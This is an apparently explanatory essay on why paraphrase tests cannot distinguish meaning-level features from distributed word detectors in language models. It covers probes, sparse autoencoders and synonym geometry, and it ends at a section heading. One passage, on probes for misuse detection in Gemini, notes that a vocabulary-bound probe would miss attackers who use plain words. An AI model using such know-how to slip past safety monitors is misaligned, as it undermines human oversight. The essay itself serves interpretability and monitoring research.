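# Why stability under paraphrase does not rule out word-cue detection in language models

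## What does a paraphrase test try to establish?

A paraphrase test is meant to show what a quantity inside a language model represents. A researcher finds a quantity that is high when a text has a certain property, rewords the text without changing its meaning, and checks whether the quantity stays high. If it does, the usual conclusion is that the quantity represents the text's meaning rather than its particular words. These tests are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal computations.

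Suppose a model writes solemnly whenever a text describes a funeral, and a researcher finds an internal quantity that is high on those texts and near zero on others. The quantity might represent an occasion that calls for solemn style, or it might only detect funeral words. The researcher can't tell which from ordinary texts, because ordinary texts about funerals are full of funeral words.

### Tokens, activations and features

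A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Funeral" is usually a single token, while a rarer word such as "catafalque" breaks into several. Each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. The embedding depends on the token alone, so "grave" starts out with the same numbers in "she knelt by the grave" and in "a grave mistake".

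The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second step (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the outcome as a running sum. After twenty layers, the numbers at one position are

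h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₂₀ + m₂₀)

where e is the embedding and each a and m is what one layer's attention and MLP steps added. The vector h is the activation for that token at that layer. By now the activations at the two graves can differ, since attention has brought in "knelt" at one of them and only "a" at the other. This is what makes it possible for a model to represent an occasion at all. But the embedding e is still a term in the sum, so unless some layer cancels it, the identity of the word remains easy to read off the activation at any depth.

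A feature, in the simplest case, is a direction in the space of activations. Its value on a token is the projection of h onto that direction, and researchers read a high value as a sign that something is present in the text. (Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly: a feature must also have a causal effect on what the model does with the concept. Paraphrase tests only look at the value.)

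One way to get such a direction is to train a linear probe. The researcher collects, say, 500 texts about funerals and 500 about other things, records an activation h for each, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the funeral texts and negative for the rest. The fitting procedure does not favour a direction that tracks the topic of funerals over one that tracks funeral vocabulary. If nearly every funeral text contains "funeral", "coffin" or "mourners", a direction that detects those words will separate the two sets well.

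A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds features without labels. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock, and its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of too many features at once. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) uses SAEs with 131,072 features each for a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. A person names a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and might label it "funeral" if they are all about funerals. Such labels can be too narrow. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might be active on any vaguely religious text.

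### What the funeral feature could be

The more interesting hypothesis is that the feature is a context feature associated with a norm of style. Linguists use the word *register* for the way language varies with the situation in which people use it, a definition that *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) takes from Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad. A norm of style is the shared expectation that a given occasion calls for a given register. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes such expectations as social constructions that depend on context. The expectation of solemnity attaches to the occasion, so people lower their voices at a funeral whether or not anyone says the word "funeral". A context feature would likewise follow the occasion. Its value should stay high when every word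 that hints at the situation is changed but the situation is the same, and it should fall when the same words are used in a situation with nothing solemn about it.

The rival hypothesis is that the feature is a distributed word detector, whose value depends on how much of the cue vocabulary is present. The cue vocabulary is all the words associated with funerals that could activate the feature by themselves, such as "funeral", "burial", "coffin", "hearse", "mourners" and "condolences", so no single word is necessary. This hypothesis makes the opposite predictions to those for the context feature. The value should fall when the vocabulary is removed, even if the text still describes a funeral, and should stay high when the vocabulary is present, whatever the text describes.

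There is also a much simpler possibility, a detector of the one word "funeral".

Earlier work on single neurons found something close to each of these. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that recur when the same kind of GPT-2-style model is trained again from scratch. The most common family it found was the "unigram" neuron, which is active almost exactly when the current token is one particular word or word piece. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that seemed to stand for athletes in a particular sport. When the researchers averaged the activation for each token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons were active on nearly anything to do with the sport, as one would expect of a distributed word detector. The same paper describes a neuron that is active on the word "return" in code written in the language Go but not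 in other programming languages. This looks like sensitivity to context, although other tokens typical of Go, earlier in the file, could explain the difference. The paper also includes a mixed case, a neuron for French text that was also active on French names in text that was not French.

The same two competing explanations come up wherever researchers claim to have found something abstract. Kialy and colleagues ask whether a model has a general concept of informal speech or a separate set of memorised slang forms for each language. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to predict what capabilities a user's request calls for, and asks whether the probes capture "abstract taxonomy or surface lexical shortcuts".

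### How the test works

In the standard paraphrase test, a researcher takes texts on which a feature is active and has a person, or more often another language model, reword them while keeping the meaning. The researcher then runs the rewordings through the model under study and compares the feature's values with those on the originals. If the values barely change, the feature has shown paraphrase invariance, and it is easy to conclude that the feature represents meaning. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) drew this conclusion about personality features in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, where they took stability under rewording as confirmation of "semantic depth". *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) uses the same reasoning.

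A paraphrase test can rule out the hypothesis that a feature detects only a particular word. If a feature detects only the word "funeral", its value should drop to about zero when the word is removed, so a value that stays high is evidence against that hypothesis. The hypothesis is worth testing because single-word neurons are common. Some features fail the test. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a probe to tell honest from dishonest models by their activations on a set of questions. On the original questions, the probe had an AUC of at least 0.9997 (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). On reworded questions, its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and replacing individual words lowered it about as much as restructuring the sentence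 or translating it into another language and back. The direction the probe found was too closely tied to the original questions to count as honesty in general.

The test depends on the paraphrase removing the cue word, but an instruction to keep the meaning does not guarantee that. "Funeral" is the shortest and most natural name for a funeral, so a paraphraser is likely to keep it.

A related test, in which a model writes new texts instead of rewording existing ones, shows how easily a cue word survives. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collect 15 passages on which an SAE feature is active, have a language model write ten new passages like them, and score the feature by the share of new passages on which it is active. One of their examples is a feature for watermelons. The new passages cover subjects as varied as retail prices, a sorbet recipe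 and a birthday competition, but all of them contain the word "watermelon". The test suits their purpose, which is to measure how reliably a feature is active on the kind of text it seems to be about. But a detector of the word "watermelon" would also get a perfect score, so the score does not show whether the feature stands for the fruit or the word.

### One sentence reworded three ways

How much a paraphrase test can establish therefore depends on what the rewording removed. The example below gives a sentence about a funeral, three rewordings of it, and what each hypothesis predicts for the feature.

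| Version | Text | Detector of "funeral" | Distributed word detector | Context feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | After the funeral, the mourners walked home from the cemetery and nobody spoke. | active | active | active |
| Word-order change | Nobody spoke as the mourners walked home from the cemetery after the funeral. | active | active | active |
| Neighbour swap | After the burial service, the bereaved walked home from the graveyard and nobody spoke. | inactive | active | active |
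| No funeral word | Six of them carried her father up the hill that morning. They walked home without him, and nobody spoke. | inactive | inactive | active |

The word-order change keeps "funeral", "mourners" and "cemetery", so even the simplest word detector passes. This test could only catch a feature that depended on the exact sequence of words, such as one that needed "after the funeral" at the start of a sentence.

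The neighbour swap goes further and removes all three cue words, so a feature that stays active on it is not a detector of "funeral". But the replacements "burial service", "bereaved" and "graveyard" are cue words too, so a detector that covers the whole family still has as much to respond to. People and models make roughly this kind of swap when asked to reword a text and keep its meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' sample pair, "empathetic" becomes "understanding" and "kindness" becomes "compassion". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses a more mechanical method, replacing the places and objects in its prompts with other places and objects. Passing a test with rewordings like these does not distinguish the context feature from the distributed word detector, because of how models represent related words.

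Only the version with no funeral word separates the two. None of its words would appear on a list of funeral terms, and a reader has to work out from six people, a hill and a missing father what kind of morning it was. That is also its weakness. Some readers will not work it out, and neither may the model, so an inactive feature could mean that it was a word detector all along or that the model never represented the occasion. An active feature is much more informative, provided that the text is as clean as it looks. This one has a flaw: "nobody spoke" appears in all four versions, and a detector of words for silence and hush would pass every test in the table. (Dropping the phrase costs little, as the rest still describes the same morning.)

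Flaws like that are hard to avoid. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested emotion features on prompts meant to evoke an emotion without naming it. The prompt for sadness is about a dog that "passed away this morning after fourteen years together". It avoids the word "sad", but "passed away" is itself a strong cue to sadness.

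### Where the two hypotheses part

On ordinary funeral texts, it makes no practical difference whether the feature represents the context or detects particular words. The difference matters when the occasion and the vocabulary don't match. Assume that the feature drives the model's style, which a paraphrase test cannot show (a researcher would have to change the feature's value and watch the output). Suppose a user writes that they carried Dad up the hill this morning and would like help with a few lines to send to his friends. A context feature would give the model what it needs to answer in a suitable tone. A word detector would stay near zero because the message contains no typical funeral words, and the reply may be too casual.

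If another user asks for ideas for a Halloween party with a coffin-shaped cake and guests dressed as mourners, the word detector activates strongly and pushes the reply towards solemnity, which doesn't suit a party. A context feature would activate only weakly, as it would on an undertaker's stock list.

Developers also use probes to watch for misuse, where mistakes can do more harm than a misjudged tone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks from a model's activations. It reports that making them robust to distribution shifts, meaning inputs of a different kind from those in training, is still hard. A probe that had learned only the vocabulary of hacking would miss an attacker who describes the job in plain words, and would flag a student who asks what a hacking term means. Testing the probe with neighbour swaps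 alone would not reveal either error.

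## Why do near-synonyms have similar representations?

After a neighbour swap, a word detector can still respond only if the new word's representation resembles the old one's. The representations of "funeral" and "burial" are usually similar because of how language models learn words. Their training text doesn't label which words mean the same, so a model can learn about a word only from the other words that appear around it.

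### Learning words from their surroundings

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trace the idea behind this kind of learning to the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference between the contexts they occur in. For example, "oculist" and "lawyer" share some contexts but not others, so their meanings differ about as much as their contexts do. The distributional hypothesis, as linguists now call it, is that words in similar contexts tend to have similar or related meanings.

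The mechanism is easiest to see in the word-vector models that came before today's language models, where each word has one fixed vector. The skip-gram model goes through a large body of text and looks at each word w together with each word c that stands within a few positions of it. It adjusts their vectors so that a score s(w,c) is high for pairs that really occur together and low for pairs drawn at random. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, give the quantity that training maximises. Slightly rearranged, the part that concerns a single word w is

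#(w) · Σ_c [ p(c|w) · log σ(s(w,c)) + k · P₀(c) · log σ(−s(w,c)) ]

where #(w) is how often w occurs, p(c|w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c, P₀(c) is how often c comes up in a random draw, k is the number of random draws for each real pair, and σ is a function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score for each pair:

s(w,c) = log [ p(c|w) / (k · P₀(c)) ]

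This expression depends on w only through p(c|w), the proportion of words near w that are c. If "wreath" makes up 0.2% of the words near "coffin" and 0.2% of the words near "casket", the training target is the same score for both. If that holds for every c, the two vectors must have similar scores against the whole vocabulary, so they can differ only slightly.

A modern language model is instead trained to predict the next token from everything before it, but this also favors similar representations for near-synonyms. Both "coffin" and "casket" are likely after "the pallbearers lowered the", and much the same text follows either word. A model therefore loses almost no accuracy by processing the two tokens in nearly the same way. Treating them identically would make it slightly less accurate, because "casket" is more American and can also mean a jewelry box, so their representations end up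 similar but not identical.

### Opposites and associated words

The formula gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, without referring to what the words mean. This applies to many words that are not near-synonyms.

Opposites are the best-known example of words that have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. A restaurant can be expensive or inexpensive, and the rest of the sentence hardly changes. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of fixed word vectors, were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". For "east", the closest word was "west", followed by "north" and "south". Nguyen and colleagues note that word-vector models place "formal" near both "conventional" and "informal". They attribute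 this to the fact that opposites can replace each other in a sentence, just as synonyms can.

Associated words also have similar representations. A second set of vectors placed pairs such as sunset and sunrise, groom and bride, and dinner and breakfast much closer together than human raters did.

Counter-fitting was an attempt to fix this by adjusting finished vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It pushes antonyms apart until their cosine similarity is no higher than 0, pulls synonyms towards a cosine similarity of 1, and tries to keep words from drifting away from their old neighbours. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people had rated for similarity rather than association. The rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58,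 compared with about 0.78 between a single human rater and the average. The antonym list from the dictionary WordNet raised it to 0.52 by itself, while the synonym list by itself raised it only to 0.46. Apparently, GloVe's vectors already reflected much of the synonym list but did not separate opposites from other close words.

The repair was incomplete, as the vectors for "groom" and "bride" were still too close afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues had similar results with a different method, which adds thesaurus information during training. With ordinary skip-gram vectors, cosine similarity distinguished antonym pairs from synonym pairs with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the thesaurus information raised the AUC to 0.90 for adjectives, but only to 0.72 for nouns.

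Both methods depend on word lists that people compiled by hand, whereas language model pretraining does not. For the funeral feature, the words near "funeral" are therefore likely to include "burial" and "memorial", but also "hearse" and "cemetery", which appear in the same scenes, and even "wedding", since weddings also have guests, a date, a service and hymns. Swapping "funeral" for "wedding" is useful to a tester because it changes the occasion while moving the representation only a little.

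### Cosine similarity in language models

A language model could in principle do better than fixed vectors, because its activations depend on the surrounding text. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It used 1,000 WordNet pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, words with a more general term ("dog" and "animal"), words with a more specific term ("dog" and "beagle"), and unrelated words, and compared their cosine similarities at the embedding layer, a middle layer and the final layer.

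Cosine similarity barely separated synonyms from antonyms. In Pythia, there was a modest difference at the embedding layer, but it disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the similarities for all types of word pairs converged towards 1, though a slight difference returned at Llama's last layer.

Linear probes did much better on the same relations. Diera and Scherp put each pair into short neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained a probe at every layer to classify the pair as one of the five kinds. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for each kind. Guessing would give about 0.20.

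| Kind of pair | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| More general term | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| More specific term | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

So Llama's activations contain information that distinguishes synonyms from opposites, even though the overall closeness of two vectors does not reveal it.

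Cao and colleagues got weaker results for synonyms and antonyms when they also probed Llama 3.1 8B, but took the two words from different sentences and gave the probe each word's own final-layer representation. They measured how far the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded that of a probe trained on random vectors. The difference was only 0.10 on synonyms and 0.15 on antonyms, against 0.46 on unrelated pairs. Results were similar for a diffusion language model and a masked language model (one that fills in blanks). The two studies probably differ because Diera and Scherp's model processed both words together and could compute how they were related, while Cao and colleagues' probe had to find the relation in two representations computed separately. The second setup is closer to applying a feature to a reworded text, where "burial" appears without "funeral" beside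 it for comparison. In that setup, it is fairly easy to tell that two words are related but hard to tell how they are related.

The near-identical cosines in Diera and Scherp's comparison may also be partly an effect of averaging. Diera and Scherp averaged activations over all tokens for their probes, and if they did the same for the cosines, part of the convergence may have nothing to do with synonyms. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs, because the activation at a single position near the start of the input is enormous whatever the text. If a shared vector of length 1,000 is added to two unrelated vectors of length 10, the cosine similarity of the sums is 0.9999. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model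 Internal Sleuthing*, found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of one small Qwen model, while Llama-3-8B stayed around 30 to 40.

Few studies directly measure how similar synonyms are at each layer of recent large models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* leaves out the troublesome position, but includes just 12 synonym pairs. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 common nouns in eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It subtracts each layer's average vector before comparing words, which removes much of what all the vectors have in common. On average, the similarities in one model correlated at 0.74 with those in the other seven, but only at 0.20 with those in FastText, another set of fixed word vectors. The nouns that are close in one language model are thus largely the same in others, and a list of neighbours from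 older word vectors would be a poor guide to them. The study does not separate synonyms from other close words, so it cannot show how near "burial" is to "funeral" at a given layer.

### Shared form against shared meaning

The best evidence on synonyms comes from *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026), a study of why single neurons often respond to several meanings. One explanation is that the model has packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron. A more mundane one is that the meanings share a word, as the two meanings of "bank" do. Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in four conditions to tell these explanations apart. The examples in the table are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

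| Condition | Target word in the first sentence | Target word in the second sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word, same sense | They held a **wake** for him. | She sang at the **wake**. |
| Same word, different sense | They held a **wake** for him. | Gulls followed the ship's **wake**. |
| Different word, same sense | They held a **wake** for him. | She sang at the **vigil**. |
| Different word, different sense | They held a **wake** for him. | He lost the **invoice**. |

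The sentences came from SemCor, a body of text in which people have marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly distinct senses and found usable synonyms for 251 of them. For each sentence, they recorded the activations inside the MLP step at the target word and measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

In all nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, similarity was highest for the same word in the same sense, followed by the same word in different senses, different words with the same sense, and different words with different senses. Sharing a word therefore made representations more similar than sharing a sense did. In the largest model, the similarity averaged over layers was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the sense.

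To express how far form outweighs meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa define a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (same word only − same sense only) / (same word and same sense − neither)

Each term is the average similarity in that condition. R is 1 if all the extra similarity comes from the word, 0 if word and sense contribute equally, and negative if sense contributes more. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last. It stayed above zero at every layer of every model tested.

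Let f be the extra similarity from a shared word and m the extra similarity from a shared sense. If the two add up, which the study found to be roughly true, then R = (f − m)/(f + m), and the share that comes from the sense is (1 − R)/2. That share is about 13% at GPT-2's first layer and a little over a third at its last, where R is 0.29. The word therefore still accounts for nearly two thirds of the extra similarity at the last layer, not 29% as the value of R might suggest.

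This result points in two directions. Shared form counts for more than shared meaning, so a researcher who sees a feature respond to the same word in many texts has learned little about meaning. But synonyms are still more alike than unrelated words are, and the formula gives the size of the effect: replacing a word with a synonym keeps between 13% and a little over a third of the extra similarity that the original word would have had. That might seem too little to keep a feature active. It is an average over thousands of neurons, though, and a feature reads a single direction, which may lie largely in the part that the synonyms share. (The advantage of synonyms is also not uniform. When Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the study on Wikipedia sentences, synonyms and unrelated words were about equally similar at a few late layers.)

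Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not remove the influence of word form. Ait Hou and Hwa call an SAE feature sense-blind if it is active for both senses of a word at about equal strength. A sense-blind feature for "wake" would be active both when the word means a vigil and when it means the trail behind a ship. Such features made up between 18% and about 33% of the features active on a typical word in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and between 19% and 36% in Pythia-410M. The proportions were nearly the same in an SAE with four times as many features, so adding features does not seem to reduce the share that are sense-blind.

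One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples is less convincing. A feature in GPT-2's eighth layer was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and they conclude that it encodes word form. But the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word, and it may just carry little information about either form or meaning.

What distinguishes a word from its synonym also occupies only a small part of the activation. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average activation for the word itself, which should leave mostly what is specific to the word. They then found the main directions along which these differences vary. Removing the top 20, under 1% of the dimensions, cut the gap between "same word only" and "same sense only" from 0.119 to 0.047 in GPT-2 and from 0.097 to 0.033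 in Pythia-1B. The ratio R fell by 37% and 51% respectively. With 50 directions removed, the gap reversed, and shared meaning had a larger effect than shared form. A feature whose direction lies outside this small part of the activation will therefore hardly change when a synonym replaces the word.

### Why a later layer does not solve the problem

R declines with depth, but not steadily, so reading the feature from a late layer may not ensure that it reflects meaning rather than words. In GPT-2, R reaches 0.42 at layer 7, rises to 0.46 at layer 9, and only then drops to its minimum. In LLaMA-2-13B, it falls from 0.91 to 0.26 within the first ten layers, rises to 0.48 by layer 20, and ends at 0.26. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, it is lowest halfway up and ends at 0.54.

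Tests on whole sentences give similar results. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses triplets of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes its meaning. In one triplet, the original is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the paraphrase describes individuals positioned close to the table, and the distractor describes the boxes as closed. A layer passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its representation of the distractor. The tests covered 125,000 triplets in which the distractor asks about a different person or thing, and 4,752 harder ones like the pizza example.

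Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models did better in their later layers than in their early ones, often with a dip in the middle, but failures on the harder triplets remained common even near the final layers. Two models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together were nearly perfect on the easier set but still struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the failures to shared words. The closeness of opposites probably also contributes, since many of the distractors differ from the original by a swap such as "open" for "closed" or "inside" for "outside", and such swaps change a representation least.

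The same study trained linear probes to recover the input token from the activation at its position. Their accuracy was very high in the first layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Triplet failures also peaked in the middle layers, so low probe accuracy does not show that words have stopped influencing the representation.

Li and Subramani ran comparable probes on 25 models to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers and less accurate in deeper ones, but the decline was smaller in models with more than 5 billion parameters. Control probes, which learned an arbitrary label for each word form, did about as well. This suggests the probes detected the surface form rather than an abstract dictionary entry, though the surface form is enough for a word detector. Cao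 and colleagues found a compatible result at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where hiding the word itself lowered the score for recognising unrelated pairs by 0.31 on average, and disrupting the context lowered it by 0.16.

Different uses of a word are not furthest apart in the last layers either. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the representations of one word in two contexts across the layers of GPT-2, a Llama model and a Qwen model. In all three, the two representations moved apart up to the middle layers and then came partly back together, even as the model's predictions for the two contexts grew more different. Cosine similarity in the later layers therefore understated a distinction the models were using.

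*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds that sentence meaning is encoded most clearly in the middle layers, which seems to contradict what Rizwan and colleagues saw. But both can be right, because meaning can be present in those layers without dominating them. The first study isolates a component of the activation shared by sentences with the same meaning, while the triplet test compares whole activations, including everything else they encode.

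Using a later layer does not by itself solve the problem, because no layer is known to represent only the meaning and not the words. Even such a layer would not fix a test that relies on neighbour swaps. The less a representation depends on the particular word, the more similar the representations of "funeral" and "burial" become, and the less the swap changes. In GPT-2, the synonym's share of the extra similarity nearly triples between the first layer and the last, so a detector for funeral words in general could pass more easily at the last layer than at the first.

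## How can a word detector stay stable when the words change?

A detector of funeral words can keep its value when a text is reworded if it responds to something all those words have in common. A small model of the representations shows how this works and how much of a feature's value can remain. The model's numbers are illustrative, and only numbers attributed to a named study are measurements.

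### What the words share

Suppose that each funeral word i has a representation of length 1 with two parts:

h_i = a·u + √(1 − a²)·r_i

All words in the family share the vector u, and r_i is specific to word i. Both vectors have length 1, and each r_i is at right angles to u and to every other word's r. In the dot product of two different words' vectors, every term except a²(u·u) is therefore zero, so their cosine similarity is a². If "funeral" and "burial" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, then a is √0.6, or about 0.775.

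What a swap does to a feature depends on the direction that the feature reads. The table compares four directions, all of length 1.

| Direction the feature reads | Value on "funeral" | Value on "burial" | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shared part, u | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 |
| The whole vector for "funeral" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The part that only "funeral" has | 0.632 | 0 | 0.632 |
| The difference between the two words' own parts | 0.447 | −0.447 | 0.894 |

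A feature along u has the value 0.775 on every word in the family and zero on any word with no component along u. It is a distributed word detector, and replacing one word in the family with another does not change its value.

The feature in the second row reads the vector of one particular word, yet its value only falls to 0.6 on "burial". If the researcher counts any value above 0.5 as active, the feature passes the paraphrase test. So passing the test does not rule out even a detector of a single word. The test reliably excludes detectors that read the word's own part, as in the third row, but it excludes the others only if the threshold is high enough.

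There is some evidence that representations have this shape. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in a taxonomy, such as "bird" and "animal", tend to occur near each other in text. They prove that the vectors of such words should then have a leading component with the same sign across the whole family, followed by components that split the family into ever finer branches. For words about organisms, the second component separates animals from plants, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. Funeral words belong to a scene rather than a taxonomy, so the proof does not cover them directly, but they also tend to occur together, which is the cause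 the proof identifies.

The shared part may have nothing to do with meaning. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 2,048 features, the direction for the prefix "ab" was roughly 0.85 times a part of its own plus 0.36 times a general part for "a". The direction for "ap" was roughly 0.84 times its own part plus 0.34 times the same general part. The general part, which represents only a first letter, is enough to give the two directions a cosine similarity of about 0.12.

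Real families also have subfamilies. "Funeral", "burial" and "memorial" name the ceremony, while "coffin" and "hearse" name objects. The model can include this by giving each group a vector g of its own:

h_i = √0.4·u + √0.3·g + √0.3·r_i

Two words in the same group now have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and two words in different groups 0.4. A feature that measures everything the ceremony words have in common has a value of 0.837 on "burial" and 0.478 on "coffin". With a threshold of 0.5, it stays active when a paraphraser replaces one name for the ceremony with another, which is the likely swap. It would turn off if "coffin" replaced "funeral", but hardly anyone would offer that as a paraphrase.

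*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) deliberately creates the extreme case, a = 1 in the model above, to protect text classifiers against attackers who swap words. Its algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. Each word gets the code of the closest synonym within a set distance that already has one, or its own code if there is no such synonym. The classifier receives only the codes, so if "funeral" and "burial" have the same code, swapping them cannot change the output, even if the classifier only counts words.

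### How far a swap can move a feature

For any feature direction w, and any two activations h and h′, the change in the feature's value has an upper limit:

|w·h′ − w·h| ≤ ‖w‖·‖h′ − h‖

For vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the distance ‖h′ − h‖ is √(2 − 2c). At a similarity of 0.6 this is 0.894, so under the bound a feature could lose almost its whole value. The bound is loose because it covers every possible direction. A feature changes by the full 0.894 only if it points along the difference between the two words' vectors, as in the last row of the table. The part the vectors share cancels in that difference, leaving √(1 − a²)·(r′ − r). A feature along u is at right angles to this, so its value doesn't change.

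When an activation moves a long way, the movement may all be in directions that don't affect the feature. A feature that stays the same despite a large movement is therefore not necessarily abstract.

When two representations are very close, the bound tightly limits how much any feature can change. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, no feature of length 1 can change by more than 0.141, so nearly every feature passes and the swap tests nothing. A simple safeguard is to run a known single-word detector on the same rewordings. If its value hardly drops either, the rewordings are too mild.

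### Several cue words in one text

So far, each text has had one cue word, but most funeral texts have several. A feature has a value at every token, so the researcher has to combine these values into one number for the text. Maximum pooling takes the highest value, mean pooling takes the average, and a third option uses only the value at the last token.

Maximum pooling makes a word detector very stable under paraphrase because one detectable word is enough to activate it. Suppose a text contains four cue words, and each independently has a 0.7 probability of being replaced by a similar word that the feature still detects. The feature stops firing only if no detectable word remains in any of the four positions, which has probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so it still fires on 99.2% of rewordings. To reduce that to 50%, a paraphraser would have to leave each position without a detectable word with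 a probability of about 84%.

Assuming independence probably overstates the survival rate, since a paraphraser who keeps one funeral word is likely to keep others. If the paraphraser always kept or replaced the words in all four slots together, the rate would be only 70%. Real rewordings presumably fall between these two cases, and longer texts have more slots where a funeral word could survive.

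People who build probes have good reasons to use a maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* defines the mean-pooled probe as

f(S) = (1/n)·Σ_j w·x_j

where x_j is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. If only a small part of a long prompt is harmful, the average dilutes the signal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* introduces a design that keeps the highest-scoring token instead, which avoids the problem. But the property that makes this design good at finding one harmful passage in a long prompt also lets a single leftover cue word carry a feature through a paraphrase test.

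With mean pooling, each lost cue word lowers the feature's value. Suppose four cue words in a 20-token sentence each have the value 0.775 and the rest have zero, so the mean is 0.155. After a rewording that keeps each cue with probability 0.7, the mean is on average 70% of what it was. Whether the feature passes as stable depends on the researcher's threshold. If it only has to keep half its value, two surviving cues are enough, and it passes 91.6% of the time.

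*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) measured this graded behaviour in paragraphs that mixed sentences about a company's environmental, social or governance record with sentences about other things. In mixed paragraphs of ten sentences, the mean-pooled probe's score correlated with the number of relevant sentences at 0.76 to 0.91. The correlation was 0.50 to 0.83 when the probe used whichever pooling method had best classified single sentences.

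However, the mean also depends on length. If a paraphraser pads the 20-token sentence to 40 tokens and keeps every funeral word, the mean halves. Rewordings should therefore be about as long as the originals.

Reading only the last token avoids the choice between mean and maximum, because attention has already gathered information there from the rest of the text. It may also be more accurate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and maximum pooling did worse than the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 in AUC. The paper attributes this to directions fitted at the last token not transferring to scoring every token. But reading the last token doesn't prevent a word detector from passing a paraphrase test, because attention can carry forward what the representations of "funeral" and "burial" have in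 common, whichever word the text uses.

### Many detectors read as one

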